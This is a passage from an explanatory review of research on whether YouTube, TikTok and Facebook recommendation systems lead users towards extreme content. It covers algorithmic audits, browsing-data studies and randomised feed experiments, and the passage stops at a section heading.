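Perhaps no step looks harmful because no step is harmful. An adult becomes curious about a subject, watches a video, finds it worthwhile and wants more. People become vegans, socialists or devout believers in this way, and most would resent the idea that somebody should have stopped them. Someone whose home town is being bombed has good reason to watch angrier videos this month than last. A good education can also change a person's views a great deal, so the size of the change isn't enough to show that something wrong was done.

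Some evidence supports this view. Cain did much of his own searching, and Pattrn notes that some researchers think rabbit holes are more common among people already inclined to seek out harmful content. A company that intervened whenever its users' opinions moved too far would also have to decide how far is too far, and many people would trust it even less with that decision than with its recommendations.

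The puzzle of the self-torturer shows that someone can accept every step and still have reason to reject the overall change. But several other conditions would have to hold for that change to wrong an adult who is content with the result. The first is that the recommendations caused a substantial part of the change. If the user would have found the same videos by searching, the platform only helped them find the videos faster.

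The change must also be bad for the user by some standard that the feed did not produce. The user's present approval cannot settle this, because the feed may have created it. Their original opinions are not a safe guide either, since people often outgrow opinions they once held firmly. A fairer test would be whether the user would still approve after seeing the whole route and learning how the system chose it, though nobody can be sure what a person would say.

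How the change came about also matters. If the user heard arguments, thought about them and found them convincing, this was persuasion, even if the arguments were bad. The complaint is stronger if the user got used to insults, or assumed that posts selected for engagement were a fair sample of how the other side behaves. Many cases will be a mixture, because a feed can show someone true stories and still mislead them by leaving out the rest.

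Lastly, the user must have had no realistic chance to notice the change and do something about it. A downloadable history gives users some chance, but few people will read 12,000 entries. A plain warning, or an easy way to start again, would weaken the complaint considerably. The platform is also to blame if it knew, or should have known, what was likely to happen and could have prevented it at a reasonable cost.

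These conditions cover only the wrong done to the user. Immigrants whom the user has learned to despise did not choose any of the videos, so the user's consent does not answer any complaint they have.

Cain's case meets some of the conditions. He came to reject the result by his own standards, but nobody knows how much of the change the recommendations caused. If the recommendations wronged him because they relied on habit and a one-sided selection, then the later ones that helped turn him to the left also wronged him, unless they persuaded him by argument.

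## Do recommendations grow more extreme as a user follows them?

Researchers can test this from outside the system with an *algorithmic audit*, in which they feed a recommender some user behaviour and record what it recommends. Most audits use *sock puppets*, which are accounts that software or researchers run to imitate a user. Findings since 2019 range from a slight pull towards moderate videos to feeds that filled with misogyny and right-wing punditry within three hours.

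### Commenters who moved right

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large attempt to answer this question. It compared mainstream media channels with three increasingly extreme political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose set of podcasters and academics, such as Joe Rogan and Jordan Peterson, who discuss controversial subjects like race and IQ. "Alt-lite" channels deny being white supremacist but flirt with related ideas, and "alt-right" channels openly promote ideas such as a white ethnostate. The study classed Stefan Molyneux as alt-lite. By his own account, Caleb Cain's path began with one of Molyneux's self-help videos.

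Outsiders cannot see what people watch on YouTube, so Ribeiro and colleagues used 72 million public comments. They identified people who had commented only on the two milder groups' videos and checked whether they later commented on alt-right videos. About 12 percent of those selected in 2017 had done so by 2018, compared with under 5 percent of people who had commented only on mainstream media channels. About 40 percent of the people commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on the milder groups' videos.

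People sometimes comment to object, but only five of 900 randomly chosen comments criticised the video. The comments are therefore good evidence that many people moved towards more extreme channels, but they don't show why. Some of these people may have been watching alt-right videos for years before they first commented on one.

The researchers recorded YouTube's recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a user who clicked on them at random for five steps. At the time, YouTube recommended whole channels as well as single videos. Starting from an alt-lite channel, the simulated user came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts when following channel recommendations, and about once in 2,000 when following video recommendations. The video figure is probably too high, because the simulation ignored the more than three quarters of video recommendations that led outside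 the channels in the study.

By contrast, Mark Ledwich, Anna Zaitsev and Anton Laukemper found in a 2022 study that the recommender tended to lead users towards mainstream or moderate videos, according to a summary by Pecher and colleagues.

### A hundred thousand sock puppets

The earlier studies by Ribeiro's team and by Ledwich and Zaitsev used accounts with no viewing history, so they couldn't measure what YouTube recommends to people who have one. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues pointed this out in 2023 in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, and gave their accounts a history. Each of 100,000 software-run accounts (sock puppets) watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each. All of an account's videos came from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. The software then recorded the account's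 homepage and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 steps, as autoplay would.

Each video got a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right) based on which well-known political figures the people who tweeted it followed. If those people followed right-wing figures 80 times in total and left-wing ones 20 times, the video scored (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.6, the start of the "very right" range.

As the very-right accounts followed recommendations, the average slant of the very-right videos they watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79. For the very-left accounts, the average moved from −0.75 to −0.79. Haroon and colleagues reasonably call these changes too small to matter, but the test left little room for larger ones because it averaged only videos already in the account's own category. The very-right average, for example, had to stay between 0.6 and 1. In a separate count, very-right videos made up a 37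 percent larger share of recommendations to very-right accounts at the end of the 20 steps than at the start. Very-left accounts had no such increase.

The researchers also counted recommendations from channels that earlier studies had listed as problematic, including conspiracy, QAnon and white-identity channels. (QAnon is a conspiracy theory that Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of child abusers.) These channels supplied 1.2 percent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth. The share then fell, probably because the lists covered fewer of the channels that came up later.

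About 36 percent of accounts got at least one such recommendation, as did 40 percent of the very-right accounts. Even with a 2 percent chance at each step, about a third of accounts would get at least one within 20 steps. But the lists were broad enough to include the Intellectual Dark Web and some socialist channels, so an interview by Joe Rogan counted the same as a white nationalist's monologue.

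### What would the user have watched anyway?

Haroon and colleagues could not compare the recommended videos with what real users would have chosen for themselves. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) designed an audit to make this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They chose 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of about 88,000 Americans from 2021 and 2022. Three quarters of the histories came from people who watched far-right channels.

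For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, choosing the top "up next" video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video. All four had given YouTube the same information, so any difference afterwards came from the person's choices.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. It stayed the same over the 60 videos. When a person had just watched several far-right videos in a row, the gap was even wider. This suggests that people watch more far-right videos after such bursts because they want to, not because the system responds too strongly to them.

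In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, however long the earlier history had been. A few were still on the homepage after 90 videos.

If partisanship were the same as intensity, δ in the simple model would be negative for these heavy viewers, because YouTube recommended milder videos than they would have picked. However, the audit took people's tastes in 2021 and 2022 as given. If YouTube had led someone to the far right in 2016, that person would appear in this data only as someone who preferred far-right videos. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the results apply only to YouTube after it changed its recommendations in 2019.

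### Real people, fixed clicks

In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) used real people instead of bots. In autumn 2020, 1,639 Americans logged into their own YouTube accounts and started from one of 24 assigned videos, while a browser plug-in recorded what YouTube recommended. Some participants clicked on whatever interested them most. Others followed a rule, such as always clicking on the second recommendation.

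Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants when people chose videos for themselves, but not when they followed the fixed rules. Mild echo chambers, in which people mostly get videos that match their politics, therefore came mainly from users' own clicks.

The video on the screen strongly influenced what YouTube recommended next, but the effect of earlier videos faded after about two videos. As people continued, the range of recommendations narrowed and moved towards moderately conservative videos, whatever the person's own politics. On average, recommendations did not move towards the extreme of the person's own side.

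The accounts that Haroon and colleagues trained on centrist videos got many right-wing recommendations. The first video on their homepage was right or very right 44 percent of the time and centrist 30 percent of the time. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, which describes an earlier version of the study by Brown and colleagues, gives two possible explanations. YouTube's whole library may lean conservative, or the system may favour the conservative videos in it.

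For the earlier version, which had 527 participants, the researchers inspected each person's path. They found 14 people, about 3 percent, whose recommendations had become both narrow and more partisan than 95 percent of all recommendations in the study. These paths were not necessarily extremist. Each participant made only 20 clicks in one sitting, far too few to show where the 14 would have ended up.

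The links between videos also give little support to the idea that recommendations trap users. Keijzer, Erhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Rabbit Holes*, mapped 154,311 recommendation links among 15,455 YouTube videos on 40 topics. Conspiracy videos formed small, sparse networks. Videos with more views got more recommendations, but a positive or negative tone made no difference. A negative tone isn't the same as contempt for an outgroup, so hostile videos could still get more recommendations.

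### Cooking, vaccines and American politics

Whether recommendations grow more extreme can depend heavily on the topic, as an experiment by Pecher and colleagues with 68 TikTok accounts shows. Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 matching videos, then spent about an hour a day on TikTok's main feed for up to 15 days. A language model used each video's description and transcript to judge whether it matched the account's interests. If it did, the software watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise it moved on after a second or two.

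Half of the accounts (32) started with an interest in cooking as well as a polarising topic, and cooking videos soon crowded out almost everything else. Another 32 started with only the polarising topic but also liked any cooking videos that TikTok showed them. Eight of these accounts followed each topic, half on each side of the argument, and together they got the following results:

| Topic | Videos on the topic in 15 days | What happened in the feed |
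|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccines | 126 | A few at the start, then cooking took over |
| Flat earth | 735 | Grew at first, then cooking overtook it after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Rose quickly after the first day and stayed at roughly 60 to 80% |

Popularity alone can't explain the contrast, because the leading hashtags on vaccines and on US politics had been used about equally often. TikTok may be deliberately holding back topics that attract misinformation. When the researchers tested their search terms, TikTok sometimes refused to show any results, often for climate change. Any suppression was incomplete, because accounts that liked flat-earth videos still got plenty of them, while accounts that liked videos debunking the theory got an average of eight in the whole period.

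Accounts that liked only one side of US politics continued to get mostly that side, with no drift in either direction. The amount of political content also stayed about the same, apart from two short dips. TikTok had adjusted its recommendations to the accounts' likes within a day or so and then kept recommending the same kind of content.

The last four accounts liked both sides of US politics equally. Videos opposing Donald Trump already made up roughly 85 percent of the political videos in their feeds at the beginning, and this share rose to roughly 90 percent over nine days. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States in January 2026 may explain this.

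The audit measured each video's topic and which side it took, but not how hostile it was. An account could have seen gentle satire of Trump on the second day and calls for violence on the fifteenth, and scored the same on both. The steep drop in climate and vaccine videos also depended on the accounts' interest in cooking. A person with no other interests would have given TikTok less to replace those topics with.

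### Feeds that filled within days or hours

In one of the best-known tests, a Facebook researcher created an account in the summer of 2019 for "Carol Smith", a conservative mother from North Carolina who was interested in parenting and Christianity and followed Fox News and Trump. According to the internal report, quoted by Vice, the pages Facebook recommended turned towards polarising content within a day. Facebook recommended conspiracy content within two days and QAnon in less than a week. It recommended QAnon groups after two days, according to an NBC News article quoted in Political Wire's *How Facebook Radicalizes Users* (2021).

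The researcher engaged with what Facebook suggested to the account, named Carol, and within days it was shown only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content, according to CBS News. This looks much more like a pathway than anything in the YouTube audits, since the account had shown no interest in conspiracy theories beforehand. But the test involved very few accounts, and it provides little evidence about users who ignore such suggestions.

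In *Recommending Toxicity*, a Dublin City University study, Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) tested TikTok and YouTube Shorts using eight accounts that imitated boys aged 16 or 18. Four searched for content from the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist communities, using terms such as the influencer Andrew Tate's name. The other four searched for things like football, gaming and gym tips. Each account went through eight rounds of 50 recommended videos, with a search between rounds. Whenever a recommended video was anti-feminist, racist or otherwise problematic, the researcher watched and liked it.

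In the first round, the researchers classed almost none of the videos on TikTok and about 6 percent of those on Shorts as toxic. By the last round, after two to three hours of viewing, the averages were 72 percent on TikTok and 75 percent on Shorts. (The report's summary gives 76 and 78 percent, which don't match its tables.) On TikTok, accounts that had searched for football ended up with about as much toxic content as those that had searched for Tate.

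The kind of content changed too. The 16-year-old "football" account on TikTok went through something close to a sequence:

| Round | Alpha masculinity | Misogyny and anti-feminism | Reactionary right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 22% | 14% | 2% |
| 6 | 8% | 44% | 32% |
| 8 | 0% | 6% | 78% |

"Alpha masculinity" means rigid ideas of manhood based on dominance, physical strength and hiding one's feelings. The "reactionary right" was mostly American punditry against transgender people and "woke" politics. None of the account's searches was about politics, so this is some of the best evidence in any audit that recommendations can lead from one hostile theme to another. But it comes from only one account, and on the other three that started with ordinary interests, alpha masculinity was still the most common kind of toxic video, or close to it, in the last round.

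Recommendations to two of the manosphere accounts on Shorts also moved from alpha masculinity to misogyny, but the researchers were searching for terms like "Red Pill" and the name of another manosphere influencer at the time. Their searches may have caused the change.

In 2026, reporters from P3 Nyheter, a news programme on Swedish Radio, created eight profiles of typical young voters and spent months scrolling through TikTok and Instagram for several hours a day. According to Scoop's *Veckans gräv 40* (2026), a page for a Swedish journalism podcast, TikTok showed Nazi material and posts glorifying violence within minutes, although the profiles had not searched for politics. Boys' profiles got much more political content than girls'.

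TikTok objected that the sample was too small to support any conclusions. The reporters answered that they had analysed more than 10,000 posts. But posts in one feed depend on each other, so eight profiles are still a small basis for comparing boys with girls, though they are enough to show that such material reached ordinary feeds. If Nazi posts appear within the first few minutes, the system has hardly had time to lead anyone to them step by step, so their appearance doesn't show that recommendations grow more extreme over time.

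### Why the audits disagree

How the accounts responded probably matters most. Under the Dublin study's rules, the 16-year-old boy in the table would have liked almost 190 toxic videos and only 35 videos from searches. Any system that ranks by engagement would therefore rank toxic videos highly for him. Pecher's accounts responded just as strongly to their topics, but they also liked cooking videos, which gave TikTok something else to recommend.

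The topic also made a difference, because the accounts interested in US politics liked cooking too and still got mostly politics. Pecher and colleagues cite a study of YouTube Shorts in which recommendations moved rapidly from the Taiwanese presidential election to entertainment. On the same service, Baker and colleagues saw recommendations go from football to Andrew Tate. There are far more clips of Tate than most boys could watch, many of them reposted by fans, while a foreign election may not hold an audience for long.

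The format affects how quickly recommendations change. A person can get through 400 short videos in an evening, and each gives the system another response to learn from. The YouTube audits that followed recommendations for 20 steps gave the system far fewer responses. A 2022 test by the charity Reset Australia, whose method Baker and colleagues adapted, found that Shorts responded more strongly to users' behaviour than ordinary YouTube did. Facebook recommended pages and groups to its test account. Joining a group can bring a stream of posts on the same theme, so accepting one suggestion may have a much larger effect than watching one video.

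Some of the disagreement between studies comes from when they were done. Another study that Pecher and colleagues cite found that during the 2024 presidential campaign, TikTok pushed accounts towards Republican content even if they had started with left-leaning videos. In January 2026, TikTok showed mostly anti-Trump videos to the accounts that liked videos from both sides. Both results may be correct. On YouTube, the audits that used real viewing histories all date from 2020 or later, while Cain says his views began to change in 2014. As Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out, nobody can now recreate the older system to test it.

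The audits also counted different things as extreme. Haroon and colleagues found that, for the same accounts, political slant showed almost no change while the share of problematic channels doubled. Slant measures which party's supporters share a video, so a routine speech by a conservative senator may score as high as a rant against immigrants. The Dublin study's "toxic" category ranged from motivational clips about manhood to open contempt for women. None of these audits measured intensity, the subject of the original accusation.

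Finally, bots have no tastes that could change. In the simple model, an audit with bots can measure δ but fixes α at zero. The bots that took YouTube's top recommendation would have done so whatever they had watched before, whereas a person who had come to enjoy angrier videos might have started to choose them. A real 16-year-old might also have got bored of the misogynistic videos and gone back to the football, but the Dublin accounts were instructed to like every one to the end.

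## Who ends up watching extremist material, and how do they get there?

Researchers have recorded what volunteers did in their own browsers over months or years to learn how many people watch extremist videos and what brought them there, because audits with bots cannot show either.

### A very small audience

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues tracked 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020, typically for about four months each. A browser extension logged the pages they visited and saved a copy of each YouTube page, including its recommendations. The researchers recruited extra people who used YouTube heavily or who had expressed resentment of women or black Americans in a 2018 survey, then weighted the results to match the adult population.

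The researchers sorted channels using lists from earlier research. Their "extremist" list included David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, and Stefan Molyneux, whose self-help video began Caleb Cain's story. "Alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's, try to make discredited views respectable by presenting them as marginalised. About 6 percent of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 15 percent watched at least one from an alternative channel.

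Most of the 6 percent watched very little, with a median of 0.6 minutes a week. About 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels came from 0.6 percent of all participants. That is only about seven people in this sample, so the exact figure is very uncertain. Mainstream news also had a concentrated audience, with 3.8 percent of participants accounting for 80 percent of the views.

Hostility to women was the best predictor of who watched extremist videos. The 2018 survey measured it with questions such as whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain about discrimination. On a scale from 1 to 5, the researchers estimated that people scoring 1 would watch about five seconds of extremist videos a week and people scoring 5 would watch 51 minutes, although the second figure could be anything from 7 minutes to almost six hours. Racial resentment predicted viewing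 only when the researchers left hostility to women out of the calculation. Feelings towards Jews did not predict viewing, which is surprising because these channels often attack Jews.

The audience was also small before YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Only about 0.05 percent belonged to the group whose political viewing was mostly far-right. That group shrank slightly after the end of 2016, but the far right's share of all time spent on YouTube rose from 0.17 percent in 2016 to 0.30 percent in 2019. These are cautious estimates, because a fifth of the videos were no longer available and the researchers had to infer which of those had been political. Even so, they imply that about 335,000 Americans watched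 far-right content in an average month.

### Subscriptions and outside links

In the 2020 data, people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 percent of views of extremist videos. Among people who watched any of these videos, subscribers averaged almost 15 minutes a week and non-subscribers averaged about two seconds.

Subscribing also leads YouTube to recommend more from the same channels. Subscribers to extremist channels were a small group, but they received 45 percent of all recommendations of extremist videos and made 49 percent of the clicks on those recommendations. The other clicks came from people who, as far as Chen and colleagues could tell, did not subscribe to any extremist channel.

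People watching mainstream news or non-political videos hardly ever got recommendations for extremist or alternative channels. On the pages of extremist videos, 54 percent of recommendations were for such channels. When people followed a recommendation from one of these pages, they chose an extremist or alternative video 74 percent of the time, so these videos made up a larger share of their choices than of the recommendations.

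About 47 percent of views of extremist videos came straight after a visit to another website, such as a search engine or a social network, only slightly more than the 41 percent for ordinary, non-political videos. The kind of website was more distinctive, with some 9 percent of extremist video views following a visit to a lightly moderated social network such as Gab or 4chan. The extension recorded only which page someone had viewed just before the video, so some of these people may not have clicked on a link there.

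Chen and colleagues also looked for movement between the two types of channel. Videos on alternative channels led to 3.8 percent of extremist views, while videos on extremist channels led to 0.8 percent of alternative views. The researchers concluded that people rarely moved from more to less extreme content in this way. However, participants watched almost six times as many alternative videos as extremist ones, so the two percentages represent similar numbers of views, with slightly more going from extremist to alternative channels.

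### One view in ten thousand

Critics of YouTube had rarely said exactly what would count as a rabbit hole. Chen and colleagues set four conditions and applied them one after another:

| Condition added | Share of all video views | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new video came from a more extreme type of channel than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
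| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One view in 10,000 met all four conditions. For extremist channels alone, the figure was one in 50,000, and 1 percent of participants had at least one such view. These rates are low, but 3 percent of American adults would be more than seven million people, and the study covered less than half a year. Most of those people may have watched one video and never returned.

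The definition counts moves from one type of channel to another, not gradual drift. If a commentator on an extremist channel grows more hateful each month, the table does not change. If Cain had been in the study and had subscribed to Molyneux after that first self-help video, the video would have counted as one event. Later recommendations of white nationalist channels would not have counted, because he would already have subscribed to a channel on the extremist list.

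YouTube had changed its recommendations the year before the study, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the old system may have recommended extremist channels more often. People who were open to such channels might already have subscribed by 2020, so the study may have observed few newcomers. The extension also did not record what people watched on their phones. The researchers therefore treat their rates as a lower limit.

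The earlier browsing data partly fill this gap. They cover 2016 to 2019, mostly before the change, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no trend in them towards more extreme videos within a single viewing session. But they counted a session as over once someone had been away from YouTube for about an hour. The user in the simple model hardly moves in a day, so a comparison within sessions would miss that kind of drift. The data also didn't include the recommendations YouTube had shown.

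### When simulated users can choose

Some audits found that recommendations led to more extreme material, while browsing data suggested that recommendations weren't the main reason people watched it. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to show how both could be true. (Horta Ribeiro also led the study of YouTube commenters.)

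The simulation has 600 users, ranging from left to right, and 600 items in five political groups. Far-left and far-right items are niche, meaning a few users value them highly and most hardly value them at all. The recommendation system has no information about politics. It finds the ten users whose histories are most similar to a given user's and suggests 20 items based on what those ten have consumed.

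When users picked from the suggestions at random, as a bot might, they saw more and more of both extremes wherever they started. For those who began with one far-right item, the far-right share of suggestions rose from about 13 percent to about 17 percent over 20 steps.

But when users were more likely to pick the items they valued more, centrists rarely got extreme suggestions and rarely chose them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared each user's choices with what the same user would have picked from the whole catalogue. They call a topic *amplified* if the recommender leads a user to consume more of it than they would have from the whole catalogue, and *deamplified* if it leads them to consume less, as when someone who would pick far-right items 25 percent of the time picks them only 15 percent of the time with the recommender. On average, the recommender deamplified both extremes. People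 who wanted more of this material would have a reason to subscribe to channels or look on other websites, as the viewers in the browsing data did.

The result depends on how niche the items are, not on their content. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues expect that harmless minority interests, such as Japanese carpentry, might show the same pattern. They tried only one set of numbers and present the model as proof that such an explanation is possible, not that it is correct for YouTube. The paradox may also be smaller than they thought, since several audits using accounts with realistic viewing histories found little or no movement towards extreme material.

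The model also keeps every user's tastes fixed, like a bot's, so it leaves out the change that matters most here. The simulation supports the idea that blind clicking is a poor guide to what people watch, but it can't show whether recommendations change what people want. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that future models include changing tastes.

### People who became more extreme

Chandio and Nithyanand started with people whose opinions had changed and looked back at what those people had watched. In August 2021 and again a year later, they asked 1,100 Americans about two issues each, from a list that included abortion, immigration and vaccines. The questions measured whether people would support an organisation that broke the law or used violence for their cause. The scale was based on work by McCauley and Moskalenko, and such support is close to the upper levels of their opinion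 pyramid.

On a seven-point scale, 158 people moved towards extremism by more than about 1.45 points on at least one issue, while 855 changed less. The comparison included only people with at least 50 recorded YouTube videos, which left 52 of the 158 and 286 of the 855. The 52 who had become more extreme had watched fewer videos on average, 1,447 compared with 1,894 for the others.

Some of the 52 may not really have changed. People's answers vary a little from one survey to the next, and the researchers used whichever of a person's two issues had moved further towards extremism. Using the larger change makes chance movements look like radicalisation more often. The average change on any single issue was between 0.06 and 0.13 points, but the average of the larger changes was 0.47.

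Over the year, the videos that the 52 watched contained 6.8 percent more angry language than the other group's and 13 percent more language of grievance, meaning complaints of injustice, but 5.8 percent less language about outgroups. The researchers counted words from preset lists, so these figures measure vocabulary, not how angry a viewer would find the videos.

The changes over time do not fit a steady climb towards extremism. From the first quarter to the last, anger in the videos watched by the 52 fell by 31 percent and grievance fell by 20 percent, while in the other group anger rose by 11 percent and grievance by 1 percent. Outgroup language rose in both groups, by about 71 percent among the 52 and 29 percent among the others if the quarterly changes are compounded.

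Chandio and Nithyanand write that the 52 watched angrier videos than the others all year, but this is hard to reconcile with their figures. If each quarter counts equally, the 52's videos would have contained about a third more anger than the others' at the start of the year and about a tenth less at the end.

If people became extreme because each video was a little angrier than the last, the anger in the videos should have risen as viewers' opinions hardened. Perhaps the starting level of anger matters more than the trend. Someone who watches angry videos every day could grow more accepting of violence without the videos getting any angrier. The simple model cannot represent this possibility because it uses one number for both what people are used to watching and what they believe.

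The rise in outgroup language could mean that viewers moved from anger to a colder hostility. But it also rose among people whose opinions hardly changed, and the year included Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which may have filled the news with talk of an enemy. The surveys also measured opinions only at the beginning and end, so nobody can tell whether someone's views hardened before or after their viewing changed.

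### Angry channels and angry viewers

The researchers also compared the videos made by 34 channels that the 52 watched especially heavily with those made by 203 channels that the group watched less than expected. The favoured channels' videos contained 39.8 percent more angry language, a much larger gap than in what the two groups of people watched. But most of the favoured channels were not extremist. They included CNN, MSNBC, Fox and *The Ben Shapiro Show*, and 70 percent were news channels, compared with 34 percent of the others. The other channels included more entertainment, such as *The Kelly Clarkson Show*, so much of the gap may simply be the difference between news and chat shows.

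Chandio and Nithyanand used a Granger test to check whether changes in new videos came before or after changes in what people watched. The test measures whether recent values of one series, such as anger in new videos, improve a forecast of another, such as anger in the videos people watch. Among the 52 viewers and their favoured channels, more anger, more language about power and more language about outgroups in new videos each predicted more of the same in what people watched three to five days later. Only for anger did viewing also predict new videos, with angrier viewing followed by angrier new videos three days later.

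This is consistent with a loop in which creators and audiences make each other angrier, but the evidence is weak. Fifty-two people cannot have changed what CNN broadcasts, so their viewing would have to reflect that of a much larger audience. Viewers and creators may instead both have been reacting to the same events. The researchers ran 24 of these tests and found six significant results, and for each one they reported the time lag that gave the strongest result, so some of the six could easily be due to chance. They also acknowledge that prediction doesn't establish cause.

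### Did the audience come first?

Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, argue that critics pay too much attention to the recommender and too little to supply and demand. YouTube made political video cheap to produce. One person with a laptop could make an hour of content in an hour and live on donations. The psychologist Jordan Peterson once earned more than 33,000 dollars a month from his supporters. Demand came from people, often young men, who were isolated, out of work or disaffected. Munger and Phillips argue that many of them already had far-right sympathies but few programmes that matched their views, and that YouTube helped them find such programmes without needing to change their minds.

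Munger and Phillips's main evidence is that views of the most extreme channels in their sample began to fall in mid-2017, well before YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would demote such material. The channels kept uploading more videos, so supply alone wasn't enough to keep views up. Munger and Phillips think that part of the audience had preferred mainstream conservatism all along and left when more channels began to offer it. They acknowledge that earlier changes to the recommender might also explain the fall, and that far-right videos may radicalise some of the keenest viewers.

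The decline is uncertain. Horta Ribeiro (2019) replied to an early draft in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*. He pointed out that YouTube had banned three of the five most-viewed alt-right channels in his data, and that some of their audience might have moved to other sites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used a different list of channels and found that time spent on far-right videos rose between 2016 and 2019.

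Horta Ribeiro also objected that a hidden audience could not explain the migration from milder to more extreme channels that his team had found in its study of comments. He thought the far right was drawing in new people. But people could also migrate without their tastes changing. Someone with white nationalist sympathies might settle for a milder channel until a white nationalist one appeared, and their comments would look the same as those of someone who had been gradually persuaded. He agreed that his study had not shown the recommender to be responsible, but said this was not evidence that it had no effect.

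Munger's later book, *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024), gives creators a less independent role. Creators see likes, views and comments immediately and adapt to them, so audiences and creators end up "radicalizing each other". This could explain why Molyneux moved further right while Cain was watching him. But the recommender still plays a part, because the views that creators respond to depend partly on which videos YouTube recommends.

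### Where the demand came from

Demand for extremist material may itself come from earlier recommendations. *Challenges in Understanding Human-Algorithm Entanglement During Online Information Consumption* argues that people and algorithms shape each other, with effects that can last beyond the viewing itself. Suppose someone clicks on one recommended video, subscribes to the channel and watches 300 more through the subscription. Recommendations would account for only 1 of the 301 views, or 0.3 percent, even though the person might not have watched any of the others without the first video.

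Chen and colleagues raise the same possibility about the resentment they measured. People's scores hardly changed between 2018 and 2020, so the attitudes were already there before the study recorded any viewing. Their origin is still unclear, because participants could have been using YouTube for more than a decade by 2018. Experiments that change people's recommendations and then measure their opinions provide better evidence. Liu et al. ran such experiments with 7,851 people and found limited effects.

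In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Munger asks how different the recommender would have had to be to prevent Cain's radicalisation. Removing a single recommendation might only have delayed it, because Cain was searching for help and Molyneux also appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. If YouTube had recommended Molyneux only to people who already subscribed to him, Cain would have needed another way to find him. He might well have found one, but some people in his position probably would not have.

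## Does the feed itself change what people think and feel?

Randomised experiments can show whether a feed changes the people who use it. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different feed, and later ask everyone the same questions. The groups start out alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the feeds caused the difference.

Many of these experiments measure *affective polarisation*, meaning dislike of the opposing political side. Participants usually rate how they feel about each party or its supporters on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

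### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Outside academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest experiments together during the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Andrew Guess works.

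Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil posts fell by almost half. Yet people's dislike of the other party, disagreement about policy and knowledge of politics did not change significantly.

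Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether hearing mostly from their own side makes people more partisan. For about half of 23,377 Facebook users, they moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed for three months. Such posts made up 36 percent of what these users saw, compared with 54 percent for the other participants. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, which included affective polarisation and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight, and their sample was large enough to detect a change of about 0.02 in affective polarisation.

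In another of the Meta experiments that Iyer summarises, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This had no significant effect on polarisation or on support for political violence.

These results are precise, but the experiments made only modest changes to what people saw. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, participants with the altered feed saw 1.24 fewer uncivil posts a day, out of more than 250 posts in all. Uncivil posts made up about 3 percent of the ordinary feed, so even halving them, as the chronological feed nearly did, would remove only a few a day.

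Three months is also short compared with the decades-long trend that people blame on social media. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 a year. If Facebook's ranking had been adding to people's hostility at that rate, three months without it would have prevented an increase of less than 0.01 standard deviations, too little for even these experiments to detect.

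Changing one person's feed also leaves the rest of the platform as it was. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, participants with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends whose own feeds Facebook was ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that the experiment also could not capture any effect of ranking on what people post.

Meta's involvement also drew criticism, although the academics had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, a professor who monitored the project, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. He still considered the studies rigorous.

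### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

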